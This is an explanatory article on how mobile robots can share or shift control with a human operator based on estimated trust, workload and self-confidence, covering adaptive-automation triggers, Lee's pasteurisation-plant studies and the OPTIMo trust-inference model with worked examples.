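# Allocating control between human and robot according to the operator's trust

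## How a robot can adjust its autonomy to its operator's trust

Many mobile robots, such as inspection rovers, drones and search-and-rescue robots, share the driving with a human operator who supervises them and can take over at any time. Trust-based control allocation is a family of methods for adjusting each one's share during the job. The robot estimates how much the operator trusts it and takes more or less control accordingly. These methods draw on research into how people come to rely on automation such as autopilots, and on robotics research into combining human and machine commands.

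Suppose a wheeled rover is patrolling a chemical plant, using a camera to follow the edge of a gravel track. An operator in a control room watches the video and can take over with a joystick. After rain, puddles reflect the sky, the software loses the edge of the track, and the rover drifts toward a ditch. The operator steers it back to the middle and lets go of the joystick. Forty metres later the rover drifts again, and this time the operator keeps control for longer.

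A robot can't observe its operator's trust directly, but it can infer changes in trust from the operator's behaviour and adjust its share of control accordingly. If the operator takes over with the joystick twice in a minute after an hour without doing so, the rover can infer that trust has dropped. It can then respond, for example by slowing down or by leaving the steering to the operator until the track is dry. The operator's trust shifts again when they see this response, and their next use of the joystick reflects the shift, so the cycle repeats.

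Xu's thesis, *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (2016), presents its robots as the first to react directly to a supervisor's loss of trust. Xu tested the approach on a simulated drone and on a self-driving all-terrain vehicle with the supervisor on board. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) proposes much the same cycle for emergency work, in which the robot would measure, model and act on trust throughout a mission.

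### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. On the gravel track, the goal is to finish the inspection round, the puddles create the uncertainty, and the operator is vulnerable because they would have to explain it if the rover ended up in a ditch.

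Trust is an attitude, so no sensor can measure it directly. Reliance is the operator's behavior, either leaving the robot in control or taking over. Lee and See distinguish the two because trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust the automation and still not use it, because they lack the time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it is worth. Reliance also depends on workload and on self-confidence, the operator's belief in their own ability to do the task by hand, which Lee and Moray studied alongside trust in the early 1990s. For example, a very good driver may take over from a rover that they trust.

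This makes the joystick log ambiguous evidence. Among the reasons Xu gives for a takeover, one is plain dissatisfaction with the robot's work. Another is a situation beyond the robot's programming, such as a headwind so strong that a drone makes progress toward its waypoint only if someone flies it there in a snaking line. The supervisor may also simply want the robot to do something else. An operator who steers the rover off the track to look at a dripping valve has lost no trust at all, and the log of that takeover can look just like the log of a rescue from the ditch. (Estimators such as Xu's OPTIMo combine takeovers with other signals for this reason among others.)

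*Tele-Traversability*, a 2026 paper on remotely driven ground robots, points out that an operator might trust a robot's terrain mapping but distrust its path planning or speed adjustments. It therefore recommends estimating trust in each function separately, as a hidden state that changes over time. The rover's operator may no longer trust its edge detection over wet gravel but still be happy to let it brake for obstacles. A single trust score would hide this difference, and a rover that acted on the score might hand back braking as well as steering.

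Most of this engineering work concerns trust in competence. Xu leaves out questions of intention, and told study participants that the robots had no purpose besides the task. Webb and Hunt use a broader notion of trust that covers capability, predictability and integrity, because a rescue robot may have to choose between watching a building and helping a civilian out of it. They think the robot should pass such decisions to a human teammate.

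Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the robot can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Both have caused harm. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. If the rover cannot follow a wet track, the operator's loss of trust is good calibration, but the same wariness on a dry track a week later is distrust. The rover cannot distinguish the two cases from the joystick log.

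### Teleoperation, autonomy and what lies between

A robot's autonomy level is how much of the task it decides and executes without the operator. The scale runs from teleoperation, in which a person directly controls the robot from a distance, to full autonomy, in which the robot performs every function itself. Operators do not always use the autonomy a robot has. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) reports that after the Fukushima Daiichi accident of 2011, workers drove the inspection robots by pure teleoperation for lack of trust, although the robots had various autonomous capabilities. Some of the drivers had only brief training, and they worked for hours in hazmat suits.

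Under switched control, either the human or the robot is in control at any moment. *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021) describes about the simplest useful version, with two modes. In one, the operator drives with a joypad. In the other, the operator clicks a point on a map, and the robot plans a route and drives there. Once such a robot is in joypad mode, its own steering software has no effect until someone or something switches the robot back.

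Under shared control, human and robot commands act on the robot at the same time. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, give the common formula, a weighted sum:

u_final = (1 − α) · u_human + α · u_robot

Here u_human and u_robot are the two commands, and α is the authority weight, a number from 0 (all human) to 1 (all robot). Suppose the rover drifts toward a ditch on its right. The operator steers 20 degrees left, but a puddle causes the software to steer 5 degrees right by mistake. With α at 0.6, the wheels turn 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 5 = 5 degrees left. The rover moves away from the ditch, but at a quarter of the angle the operator asked for, which is unlikely to improve the operator's trust much. If the rover treats the correction as a sign of lost trust and cuts α to 0.2, the same two commands turn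 the wheels 15 degrees left.

Mixed-initiative control differs from the other categories in that it specifies who may start a change of control, which can be either the human or the system. In what Chiou and colleagues call human-initiative control, only the operator can switch. On a human-initiative rover, for example, the mode changes only when the operator presses a button on the joypad, so a robot that has detected a loss of trust can at most suggest pressing it. A robot needs mixed-initiative control to switch modes based on its own estimate of trust.

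That authority can create conflict, because the operator may press the button for autonomy just as the software has decided on manual driving, and the two may keep undoing each other's choices. Chiou and colleagues observed this conflict for control in an experiment with a physical robot and named it one of the two main challenges for mixed-initiative systems. In *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics*, Panagopoulos (2022) later reduced the conflict in a simulated disaster-response task by giving the switching software information about the operator's state and intent, and collisions also fell.

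### The supervisor-worker team

The rover and its operator form what Xu calls a supervisor-worker team, in which an autonomous robot does the task and a person watches and sometimes takes over. The team is asymmetric in both authority and trust. In Xu's design, a component that receives commands from both always gives the human's priority, and the robot carries them out without checking whether they are sensible or safe, even if the operator steers it into the ditch. The operator's trust in the robot rises and falls, while Xu assumes that the robot always trusts the operator completely. Later designs drop that assumption and let the robot score the operator's commands.

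In Xu's team, the supervisor intervenes by controlling steering and speed with a joystick. This gives the robot a continuous stream of input, which lets it track the operator's trust from moment to moment. Most remote supervision is coarser, with the human setting waypoints or whole missions. An operator who sends one waypoint every ten minutes gives the robot very little evidence of their trust.

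Inferring trust from a lack of intervention also assumes that the supervisor pays attention the whole time. An untouched joystick is a sign of trust only if somebody is watching the screen. An operator who has gone to answer the phone produces the same log as one who is content, so a rover that interpreted the lack of input as trust would take on more autonomy just when nobody was supervising it.

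### What a robot may do when trust falls

Suppose the rover has inferred, correctly, that its operator trusts it less than before. There are at least three policies it might follow.

A robot can give up some control when its operator doesn't trust it enough. Webb and Hunt reason that a task requires a certain amount of trust, and that when the operator has less, the team can either raise the operator's trust or reduce the amount required. Lowering the robot's autonomy reduces the amount required, because a robot that does less needs less trust. The rover hands the steering to the operator, and the round continues. This takes up the operator's time and attention, which the rover was meant to save. It also prevents the rover from showing that its steering has improved.

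A robot can also change its behaviour to regain trust. Xu calls this a trust-seeking robot and compares it to a junior assistant who notices that the lead engineer has stopped delegating and tries to do better. The rover might slow down and keep to the middle of the track, or learn from the operator's corrections. The order of tasks can also help. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), a robot handled bottles, a can and a glass while a participant stood by and could intervene. A planner that modelled trust started with the bottles, where a mistake would matter little, and left the glass for last. Compared with a short-sighted policy, this planner reduced interventions on the can to zero and those on the glass by 71%.

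Behaving as a supervisor expects can build trust, but it is often a less efficient way to do the job, as Zahedi (2021) notes in *Trust-Aware Planning*. In Zahedi's model, the robot accepts this inefficiency early on. Once trust is high enough, it pursues the team's goal directly, without explaining itself. A rover that drives slowly to reassure its operator finishes its round late, and whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how many more rounds the two will do together.

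The remaining policy is for the robot to keep control because it is performing well. The argument for this is that the operator's trust may be miscalibrated, and a robot that follows it inherits the error. In *Trust-Based Control and Motion Planning for Multi-Robot Systems*, a set of slides from Clemson University, Wang says that improper trust leads to a disproportionate allocation of autonomy, which worsens performance and increases workload. Wang proposes an automated decision aid that uses a computed, objective measure of trust. If the track has dried and the rover has held its line for the last kilometre, while the operator would be steering through a delayed video link, handing over control would make the driving worse. But the policy relies on the robot's assessment of itself, and software that mistakes a puddle for the edge of a track may report that all is well. In a supervisor-worker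 team, the operator can also still take over at will, so the policy only stops the robot from offering control.

These policies can conflict, especially when trust is already low. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) simulated a threat-detecting robot with an added reward for gaining its teammate's trust. For a trustworthy robot that began with high trust, the extra reward did not harm the team's long-term performance. When trust began low, trying to gain it made performance worse. The human in these simulations was a model, so the result shows that the conflict is possible but provides little evidence of how often it occurs with real operators.

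A robot can sometimes hand over control and raise its operator's trust with the same action. *When To Seek Help* (2024) studied a robot that could try to collect an object by itself or ask its human supervisor for help. From the first set of experiments, the researchers estimated that most participants were more likely to intervene when trust was low, particularly on complex tasks, and that asking for help on a complex task could raise trust. In a second set, a policy that took trust into account outperformed the best policy that ignored it. A rover that stops at a puddle and asks the operator to drive through may therefore regain some trust, but the same may not hold if it asks for help on easy terrain such as dry gravel.

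More trust is not always better for the team. Webb and Hunt also want robots to reduce the operator's trust when the robots' capabilities are becoming a poor match for the task.

### How common the approach is

Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Control/Autonomy*, surveyed 195 papers published from 2020 to 2024 in three general robotics venues. The history they give of the field's terms explains some of the confusion about them. "Supervisory control" came first, in the 1960s, and described a human sending high-level commands to a machine that works out the details. "Shared control" followed in the early 1970s, in work for the space programme, and "shared autonomy" about twenty years later. Some researchers now distinguish the last two by whether the human or the system adjusts the autonomy level, but the survey uses them interchangeably, and broadly enough to include "traded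 control", another name for switched control.

The survey sorts the papers by the main benefit to the human:

| Main benefit | Papers | Typical method |
|---|---|---|
| Better input | 111 | The robot refines or blends imperfect commands |
| Less input | 43 | The human controls a few dimensions and the robot the rest |
| Less time | 31 | The robot works alone and calls the human when needed |
| More output | 10 | One person directs several robots |

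Blending of inputs appears in 32 papers and traded control in 12. Trust has no separate category. In their discussion, Hagenow and colleagues name just three methods that measure it to allocate control or to judge the robot's reliability. The usual triggers for calling in the human are the phase of the task and the robot's own confidence. Three in 195 is probably an undercount for the whole field, because the search required the words "shared control" or "shared autonomy" and left out the main conference on human-robot interaction. It could therefore have missed work described as "mixed-initiative" or "trust-aware". Within mainstream robotics, though, trust is an unusual signal for allocating control, and several others are well established.

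## Choosing the trigger for a change of control, from workload to trust

The best-established signals for moving control between a person and a machine come from research on aircraft cockpits. In adaptive automation, the machine takes over tasks or returns them during operation, according to a criterion its designers set in advance. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, traces the idea to a 1974 US Air Force project at the University of Illinois. The engineers there found situations where the pilot and the computer chose reasonable but conflicting courses of action. Designers at the time usually listed what people and machines each do better, then assigned every task permanently to one or the other. But a pilot who does a task well when fresh may do it badly after hours of flying, so the engineers began to ask when each should do it.

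Not every change of control during operation counts as adaptive. In Inagaki's example, pilots have prepared for an automatic landing when strong winds force them to use the opposite end of the runway, which lacks the equipment for automatic landings. They switch off the autopilot and fly the approach by hand, over mountains and short of time. That change was not based on any criterion about safety, performance or workload, and it made the pilots' job harder.

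A trigger is a criterion for changing control, written as an if-then rule such as "if the operator's workload falls below a set value, return the steering to them". The designer must choose the signal, the value and the direction of the change.

One practical reason to let the machine act on the rule comes from the engineer William Rouse, whom Inagaki quotes as arguing that a person with enough spare capacity to instruct an aid could probably do the task without it. The experiments Inagaki reviews had mixed results. In a 1991 experiment, participants managed a simulated system's resources better when they decided themselves when to automate a tracking task. In a 1993 experiment, tired participants were less likely to switch on the automation, even when they were supposed to use it. An operator who has to press a button to get help from a rover may therefore be slowest to press it when they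 most need help.

### Events, performance, physiology and models

A critical-event trigger transfers control when a specific event occurs. The designer needs a way to detect the event but doesn't need a theory of the operator. Some combat aircraft carry a system that warns the pilot to pull up when it predicts a collision with the ground, and flies the manoeuvre itself if the pilot does not respond. Inagaki takes a naval example from *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992). The Aegis combat system has a fully automatic mode for attacks that leave the crew too little time to act, and another mode in which a person must still press the fire button.

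On the rover, the event might be a wheel coming within half a metre of the ditch. Designers of such triggers assume the event pushes the operator's workload too high, but the same event can affect two operators' workloads very differently. The rover may take control from an operator who is already steering smoothly away from the ditch. It may also fail to help an operator who is struggling with three phone calls on a clear stretch of track, because no event has occurred.

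Performance triggers change control when the job starts going worse, for example when tracking error grows or reactions slow. Chiou and colleagues' switching software works this way, comparing the robot's progress with an expert's. These triggers detect problems that no designer listed as events, but only after the problems have begun. Another difficulty, described in de Greef and Arciszewski's *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, is that real work often provides no agreed correct answer to score against. A ship's crew that labels a radar contact "friendly" may not learn for some time whether it was right. Many laboratory studies avoid this problem by adding an artificial second task and treating a decline in performance on it as an early warning. That is hard to do in a real control room, where the operator is already busy.

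A performance trigger can also misfire because it ignores the cause of poor performance and the operator's other tasks. If the video link lags, steering gets worse even though the operator is fine. The opposite error, overlooking an operator who is struggling, is harder to spot. Inagaki points out that people under pressure can keep doing one task very well by neglecting others that seem less critical. An operator might hold the rover in the middle of the track but miss two alarms, and a trigger based on steering error would not detect the problem.

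Physiological triggers use signs of mental effort such as heart rate, pupil size or brain waves. They suit supervision because a person who mostly watches produces little behaviour to measure, but their heart and brain still provide a continuous signal. The readings lag, however, because the body reacts after workload has risen. De Greef and Arciszewski add that people often compensate for a harder task by trying harder. The sensors then show high workload, and the rover takes the steering from someone who is concentrating and driving well. Some sensors are also too sensitive to momentary fluctuations, and some operators will not accept being monitored all day.

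Model-based triggers calculate the operator's state from their current tasks. One early model treated the pilot as a single server with a queue of instruments to check, and moved the flying task to the front whenever the error on its display grew large. Multiple resource theory predicts that two tasks will interfere if they use the same mental resource. For example, steering is harder while reading a map, which is also a spatial task, than while listening to a spoken message. Other models compare the operator's actions with scripts for known plans. With a script for inspecting a valve, the rover could recognise a detour to a dripping valve as a plan and not mistake it for a rescue.

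Since a model can predict overload, the machine can act before performance drops. But a model of the average operator fits neither someone with capacity to spare nor someone already at their limit, so Inagaki favours measurement when the aim is to adapt to an individual.

Even with a good model, the appropriate degree of automation can depend on whether workload, speed or another measure triggers the change of control. Inagaki describes a simulation of an emergency procedure for a burst steam-generator tube in a nuclear plant. The crew finished soonest, on average, when the automation announced each action and gave them a limited time to veto it. Their mental workload, however, was lowest when the automation acted and then informed them.

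### Two early experiments

At NASA's Langley Research Center, Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, built a closed loop around the operator's brain waves. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the power of the waves in several frequency bands, and software combined them into an index of engagement:

engagement = beta / (alpha + theta)

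Beta waves tend to strengthen with arousal, and researchers had linked weak beta and strong theta waves to poor attention. If an operator's beta, alpha and theta power are 12, 10 and 14 in some unit, the index is 12/(10 + 14), or 0.5. If the operator's attention drifts and the values become 9, 12 and 18, the index falls to 9/(12 + 18), or 0.3.

Freeman (1995), in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance*, explains that the software gave the operator a tracking task to do by hand when the index was falling and automated the task when it was rising. This negative feedback should keep engagement within a narrow range. Pope and colleagues also reversed the rule, which should drive engagement to extremes, and compared the results to choose among four candidate indices. If an index reflects engagement, the normal rule should produce frequent switches and the reversed rule should produce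 long stretches in one mode. The formula above matched this pattern best. This was a neat way to test a signal whose true value nobody could observe, though only six people took part.

Freeman repeated the experiment with 36 students, twelve for each of three indices, and checked whether the loop improved their work. The same index again gave the expected switching pattern. Technical problems left performance data for only 18 students, whose average tracking error was 11.07 under the normal rule, about 8% lower than the 12.03 under the reversed rule. The reversed rule is also a weak baseline, because it gives people work when they are already aroused and removes it when they are drifting. The result therefore doesn't show that the loop is better than leaving the task in manual mode throughout. The advantage did not differ significantly between indices, so the experiment didn't show that the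 best index for switching also led to the best tracking.

The other experiment tested whether a period of manual work makes people better at supervising automation. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), participants flew a simulator for three 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engines, and they were supposed to notice when the automation failed. One group took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In a second group, only participants who had missed too many failures took it over. The task stayed automated throughout for the control groups.

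All the groups noticed few failures in the first 40 minutes under automation. After the ten minutes of manual work, both adaptive groups detected significantly more failures than before, even though the automation was monitoring the engines again. The performance trigger spares people who are already supervising well from the manual work. For a rover, the result suggests handing the steering back to the operator now and then on easy ground, before they lose awareness of how it drives.

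In both experiments the machine returned work to people who had too little to do. To prevent overload, it would also have to take work from people who had too much. De Greef and Arciszewski describe the aim as keeping the operator's workload within a proper range. For instance, if workload is measured from 0 to 100, the rover might take over the steering above 70 and return it below 30.

### Trust and self-confidence in a pasteurisation plant

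None of these triggers involves the operator's opinion of the machine. Trust entered the subject through research on how people choose between manual and automatic control. John Lee and Neville Moray studied this choice using a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automatic controllers. Operators could use each controller or do its job by hand.

*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments with the plant. Operators rated their trust in the controllers and their self-confidence in manual control over a series of trials, while faults disturbed the plant. In the first experiment, a fault affected trust over several trials, even when the fault was brief. In the second, operators tended to use automatic control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control when it was the other way round.

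Lee fitted a time-series model, which relates each trial to earlier ones. A simplified version looks like this:

A(t) = φ · A(t − 1) + k · (T(t) − S(t)) + b + e(t)

A(t) is the percentage of trial t that a controller spends in automatic mode. T and S are the ratings of trust and self-confidence, and b is the operator's personal bias toward automation. The factor φ sets how much of the previous trial's habit carries over, k sets the weight of the difference between the ratings, and e is the variation not explained by the model.

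With invented values of 0.5 for φ, 5 for k and 30 for b, an operator who used automatic control for 60% of the last trial and rates trust at 7 and self-confidence at 5 will use it for 0.5 × 60 + 5 × 2 + 30 = 70% of this one. If a fault then cuts trust to 3, use falls to 0.5 × 70 − 5 × 2 + 30 = 55% in the next trial and 47.5% in the one after. It settles toward 40% if the ratings stay the same. The operator's behaviour keeps changing for several trials after their trust has stopped falling, so a robot monitoring only the behaviour would detect the loss of trust late.

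Lee's full model accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in the use of the three controllers. That is a close fit for human behaviour, but part of it may come from habit, because a model that includes past values fits well whenever operators leave a controller as it was. In the third experiment, the result held with different faults, and the personal biases corresponded to operators' general attitudes to automation. Two operators with the same ratings may therefore rely on the machine to different degrees, in which case a single trust threshold will be wrong for at least one of them.

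With a trust trigger, the machine makes the choice that Lee's operators made for themselves. If the rover estimates that trust has fallen below self-confidence, it can hand over the steering before the operator reaches for the joystick. But the model describes the choices operators made, good or bad. An operator who overrates their own driving would have a high S, so a rover that followed the rule would give them the steering more often.

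Later work supports pairing trust with self-confidence and shows that workload also affects whether people use automation. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, reviewed the evidence on trust and reliance, concluded that the two correlate too weakly for one to be used as a measure of the other, and then ran three experiments. In a warehouse-management task, people used the automation more when their trust was higher and their self-confidence lower, but making the task harder had no effect on use. In a search for hostile ships with four levels of difficulty, use differed between the easiest and the hardest. The third experiment used the same ship task and found that perceived workload influenced use of the automation, as did changes in the gap between trust and self-confidence.

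Researchers still study trust and self-confidence together. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025) examines automation whose reliability changes over time. *The Interplay Between Driver Dynamic Trust and Their Self-Confidence in Monitoring Automation* (2025) examines drivers' moment-to-moment trust and their confidence in monitoring the automation. For a rover's supervisor, confidence in monitoring may matter as much as confidence in steering.

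### An overloaded operator who distrusts the robot

Workload and trust can call for opposite changes of control. Suppose it is raining at the chemical plant again and a pressure alarm has gone off on a tank. The operator is on the phone to the maintenance crew while steering the rover around puddles. The rover drifted toward the ditch twice this morning, so the operator rates their trust in its steering at 3 out of 10. The rover is set to steer if workload is above 70, but also to leave the steering to the operator if trust is below 5.

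With invented figures for the effort that each job takes, the operator's workload looks like this:

| Who steers | Alarm and phone | Steering | Watching the rover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator | 55 | 30 | 0 | 85 |
| The rover, if the operator trusts it | 55 | 0 | 5 | 60 |
| The rover, if the operator distrusts it | 55 | 0 | 20 | 75 |

Under the workload rule, the rover takes over the steering. If the operator trusted the rover, this would cut the total workload from 85 to 60. Here the operator does not trust it and keeps looking back at the video, so the total falls only to 75, which is still above the limit. The figures are made up, but Lee's fourth experiment supports the direction of the effect, since operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it. If the rover then drifts a third time, the operator has to drop the phone and grab the joystick.

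A takeover that the operator did not ask for may itself also reduce the operator's trust. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, examined how far people trust automation that can change its own level and make decisions when time is short. They considered such automation necessary for safety but thought it far from obvious that people would accept it.

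The trust rule leaves the steering with the operator, whose workload is at 85 and who must neglect either the track or the tank. The rule may also keep trust low. Pearson (2016) describes an experiment in which participants chose the safest route for a military convoy, with conflicting advice from an automated tool and a person. As their workload rose, their trust in the tool fell. If rover operators react in the same way, the alarm could push trust below the threshold without any change in the rover's driving. The rule would then give the operator more to do, which would keep trust from recovering.

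What matters most is whether the rover can follow the track in the rain, and neither signal shows that. If it can, the workload rule gives the better result despite the operator's doubts. If it can't, both rules are bad, and the rover should stop and wait until the operator is off the phone. An inspection rover can usually wait, though a drone low on battery may not be able to.

Lee's comparison of trust with self-confidence handles this case somewhat better than a threshold on trust alone. On a quiet day, the operator might rate their trust in the rover at 3 and their own driving at 8, so they would want the joystick. On the phone, with one hand free, they might rate their driving at 2, which is below their trust, so both the comparison and the workload rule would give the rover control. This only works if operators notice that they are driving worse. Designers can't count on that, because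 self-confidence in Patton's warehouse experiment did not change between the easier and harder versions of the task.

The rover could also take over only the part that the operator still trusts it with, such as braking. It would slow to walking pace and brake for obstacles. The operator would still have to steer, but would have more time for each correction.

### Combining signals

Workload remains important in shared control, though often as a way to evaluate a finished system. In the survey by Hagenow and colleagues, the most common evaluation tool was the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on how demanding a task felt. Only 23 of the 195 papers used physiological signals as an input. Studies with more than two participants had a median of ten, which is few for tuning a trigger that has to suit operators who differ as much as Lee's did.

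De Greef and Arciszewski recommend combining signals, because a combination is less vulnerable to the ambiguities of each. Their design for naval command teams helps in two ways. The system uses a measure of performance and a model of mental load to judge when the crew as a whole is overloaded, and then takes over some of the radar contacts. A separate safety net catches individual contacts that a crew member has missed, such as an unidentified aircraft inside a set range.

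The naval system also assesses every contact itself, whoever is responsible for it. The difference between its assessment and the crew's can therefore serve as a signal, without an artificial second task. A rover could likewise compute a steering command while the operator drives. A large difference between the rover's command and the operator's would indicate a disagreement, although the rover may well be the one that is wrong when there are puddles on the track.

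In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (September 2026), Liang, Tian and colleagues had people remotely operate two robot arms to sort blocks and test tubes. Software estimated the operator's emotional state from video of the face, heart signals and the motion of the arms, then added up the probabilities that the operator was fatigued, frustrated, stressed or sad. If the sum stayed above a threshold for a full second, and enough time had passed since the last intervention, the robot took over one arm to carry out a movement. It did not hand the arm back merely because the operator seemed calmer.

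Thirty people took part, ten in each of three groups. Afterwards they labelled their own states from recordings:

| Group | Productive | Neutral | Adverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | 56.7% | 29.9% | 13.4% |
| Help triggered by geometry | 71.4% | 19.6% | 9.0% |
| Help triggered by emotional state | 79.2% | 9.9% | 11.0% |

The group with the emotional trigger was in a productive state (focused or happy) most often. The trigger was meant to reduce adverse states, but this group reported more of them than the group whose help depended on geometry. On the hardest task, putting test tubes in a rack, the emotional-trigger group completed 40% of the work on average, compared with 53% under manual control and 57% with the geometric trigger. It also gave the highest mental workload ratings on the first two tasks.

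The software identified the operator's state correctly in only 25.9% of cases. Liang and colleagues attribute this partly to misleading facial expressions, since some people look tense when they are concentrating well and others smile when they are confused. The help therefore probably seldom came at the right moments, and some of the benefit over manual control may have come from having help, whatever its timing. The geometric trigger, which used no information about the operator, achieved more than half of the gain in productive states.

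Some recent work adds the operator's skill as a signal. Skill differs from self-confidence, which can be mistaken. If two people supervise a fleet of rovers, the less busy person may be worse at driving a rover out of a ditch. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026), which deals with assigning failed robots to human operators, criticises methods that follow workload in real time for ignoring each operator's skill, and methods that do consider skill for assessing it only once, in advance.

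A rover that uses several signals needs a rule for what to do when they conflict. If it averaged the two rules from the alarm episode, it might set the authority weight at one half, and the distracted operator would have to steer against software they distrust. A fixed order of priority avoids this. The rover could first brake for the ditch regardless of the other signals, next stop if its own steering is doubtful and stopping is safe, and only then consider workload and trust. A designer could instead compare the expected loss from each allocation, which requires an estimate of how well the rover and the operator would each drive.

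## Estimating the operator's trust while the robot works

To adjust its share of control to the operator's trust, the rover needs a new trust estimate every few seconds. It can't ask for each one, because rating trust that often would leave the operator little attention for anything else. In 2015, Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek published the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model (OPTIMo), which infers trust mostly from evidence the robot already has. Xu's thesis describes the model in full.

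Some earlier models predicted trust from the robot's performance, since good work should raise trust and failures should lower it. Others inferred trust from the operator's reactions. OPTIMo combines the two approaches by predicting trust from performance and then correcting the prediction when the operator's behaviour doesn't fit it.

Two experiments shaped this design, both using a simulated drone that followed roads, coastlines and similar boundaries by camera while a participant watched the video and could steer. In the first, 30 people rated their trust before and after short flights, some with staged failures. Differences between people, such as their experience and attitudes, explained the changes in trust far better than the drone's behaviour did. Xu then fitted a linear model without those personal details, since a robot may know nothing about a new operator. The model's typical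 error for people outside the training data was 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1. Xu considered this only moderately useful and decided to fit the next model to each person separately.

The second experiment, with 21 robotics researchers, supplied the data for OPTIMo. Participants' trust ratings correlated strongly with how often they took over but only weakly with the software's failure rate, so OPTIMo lets takeovers override a prediction based on performance.

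### Five kinds of evidence

OPTIMo divides time into windows, which last three seconds in the real-time version. For each window, it records up to five values:

| Symbol | Evidence | Values | Example on the rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Performance | 0 to 1 | Share of camera frames in which the software finds the edge of the track |
| i | Takeover | 0 or 1 | The operator uses the joystick during the window |
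| e | Outside cause | 0 or 1 | The task changes to a different track |
| c | Button press | −1, 0 or +1 | The operator reports trust lost, unchanged or gained |
| f | Rating | 0 to 1 | The operator marks their trust on a slider |

The first three are available in every window, and the other two are optional. In the experiment, an icon and a vibrating gamepad prompted participants to press a button every five to ten seconds. They gave a rating only in the breaks between sessions.

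The thesis describes p in one place as the share of frames in which the software failed. But its worked examples treat 1 as success, and the equations give sensible results only when p is read that way.

### How performance changes trust

The model predicts trust in window k from trust in the previous window:

t(k) = t(k − 1) + b + w · p(k) + d · (p(k) − p(k − 1))

Here b is a constant drift, w is the weight of current performance, and d is the weight of a change in performance. Xu publishes the values for one participant: b = −0.0089, w = 0.0153 and d = 0.0029. If this person supervised the rover, their trust would change as follows:

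| Rover's performance | Calculation | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Good, as before | −0.0089 + 0.0153 | +0.0064 |
| First failure | −0.0089 − 0.0029 | −0.0118 |
| Still failing | −0.0089 | −0.0089 |
| Recovery | −0.0089 + 0.0153 + 0.0029 | +0.0093 |

A minute of good driving contains 20 windows and raises trust by 0.128. A minute of failure lowers it by 0.181, so this operator loses trust about 40% faster than they gain it. Xu noticed a similar pattern in many other participants.

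These are average changes. In the model, the actual change varies around the average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.005, cut off so that trust stays between 0 and 1. The standard deviation is almost as large as the average rise in a good window, so under the model there is always some chance that trust fell even though the rover drove well.

### What a takeover reveals

The second part of the model gives the probability of a takeover. It is a logistic model, which adds up weighted causes and converts the sum x to a probability with S(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), where e⁻ˣ is the usual exponential function. For the same participant:

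P(takeover) = S(131.2 − 157.1 · t − 9887 · Δt + 83.84 · e)

The first number is the person's general inclination to intervene, Δt is the change in trust since the last window, and the final e is the outside cause from the table of evidence. If trust is steady and there is no outside cause, the probability passes 50% where 157.1 · t equals 131.2, at a trust of about 0.835. The transition is very sharp:

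| Steady trust | Probability of a takeover |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99.6% |
| 0.82 | 91.5% |
| 0.835 | 50% |
| 0.85 | 8.8% |
| 0.90 | less than 0.01% |

Trust is rarely steady, though, and for this person its direction matters more than its level, so a takeover is mainly evidence that trust has just fallen and only secondarily that it is low. The fall of 0.0118 after a first failure adds about 117 to the sum, as much as lowering trust by 0.74 would. The model therefore predicts a takeover after a failure even if trust was nearly 1. When trust is rising by 0.0064 per window, the trust level at which a takeover is 50% likely drops from 0.835 to about 0.43, so the model predicts that a doubtful operator will leave a steadily improving rover alone.

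OPTIMo combines the two parts with a Bayesian filter, which keeps a probability for each level of trust and revises it as evidence arrives. The software divides the trust range from 0 to 1 into 300 bins. All bins start equally probable, because participants found it hard to say how much they trusted a robot they had never used. In each window, the filter first moves and spreads the probabilities according to the trust update. It then multiplies each one by the probability of what the operator did, given that level of trust and the change that led to it, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

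Suppose trust is steady and is either 0.82 or 0.86, with a 50% probability of each. If the operator takes over, the filter multiplies the probability of 0.82 by 0.915 and that of 0.86 by 0.020. After rescaling, the probability that trust is 0.82 is 98%. If the operator leaves the rover alone, that probability falls from 50% to 8%. When there is an outside cause for taking over, a takeover is almost certain at either level, so it leaves both probabilities at 50%.

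The filter treats button presses and ratings in the same way. It allows a rating to differ from actual trust, with a standard deviation of 0.1. For the buttons, it uses another logistic model, with a term for accidental presses. When trust is steady, the model with this participant's values gives "gained" and "lost" a probability of about 41% each and "unchanged" only 19%. This matches what several participants told Xu, that they found it hard to resist pressing "gained" or "lost".

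### Fitting the model to one person

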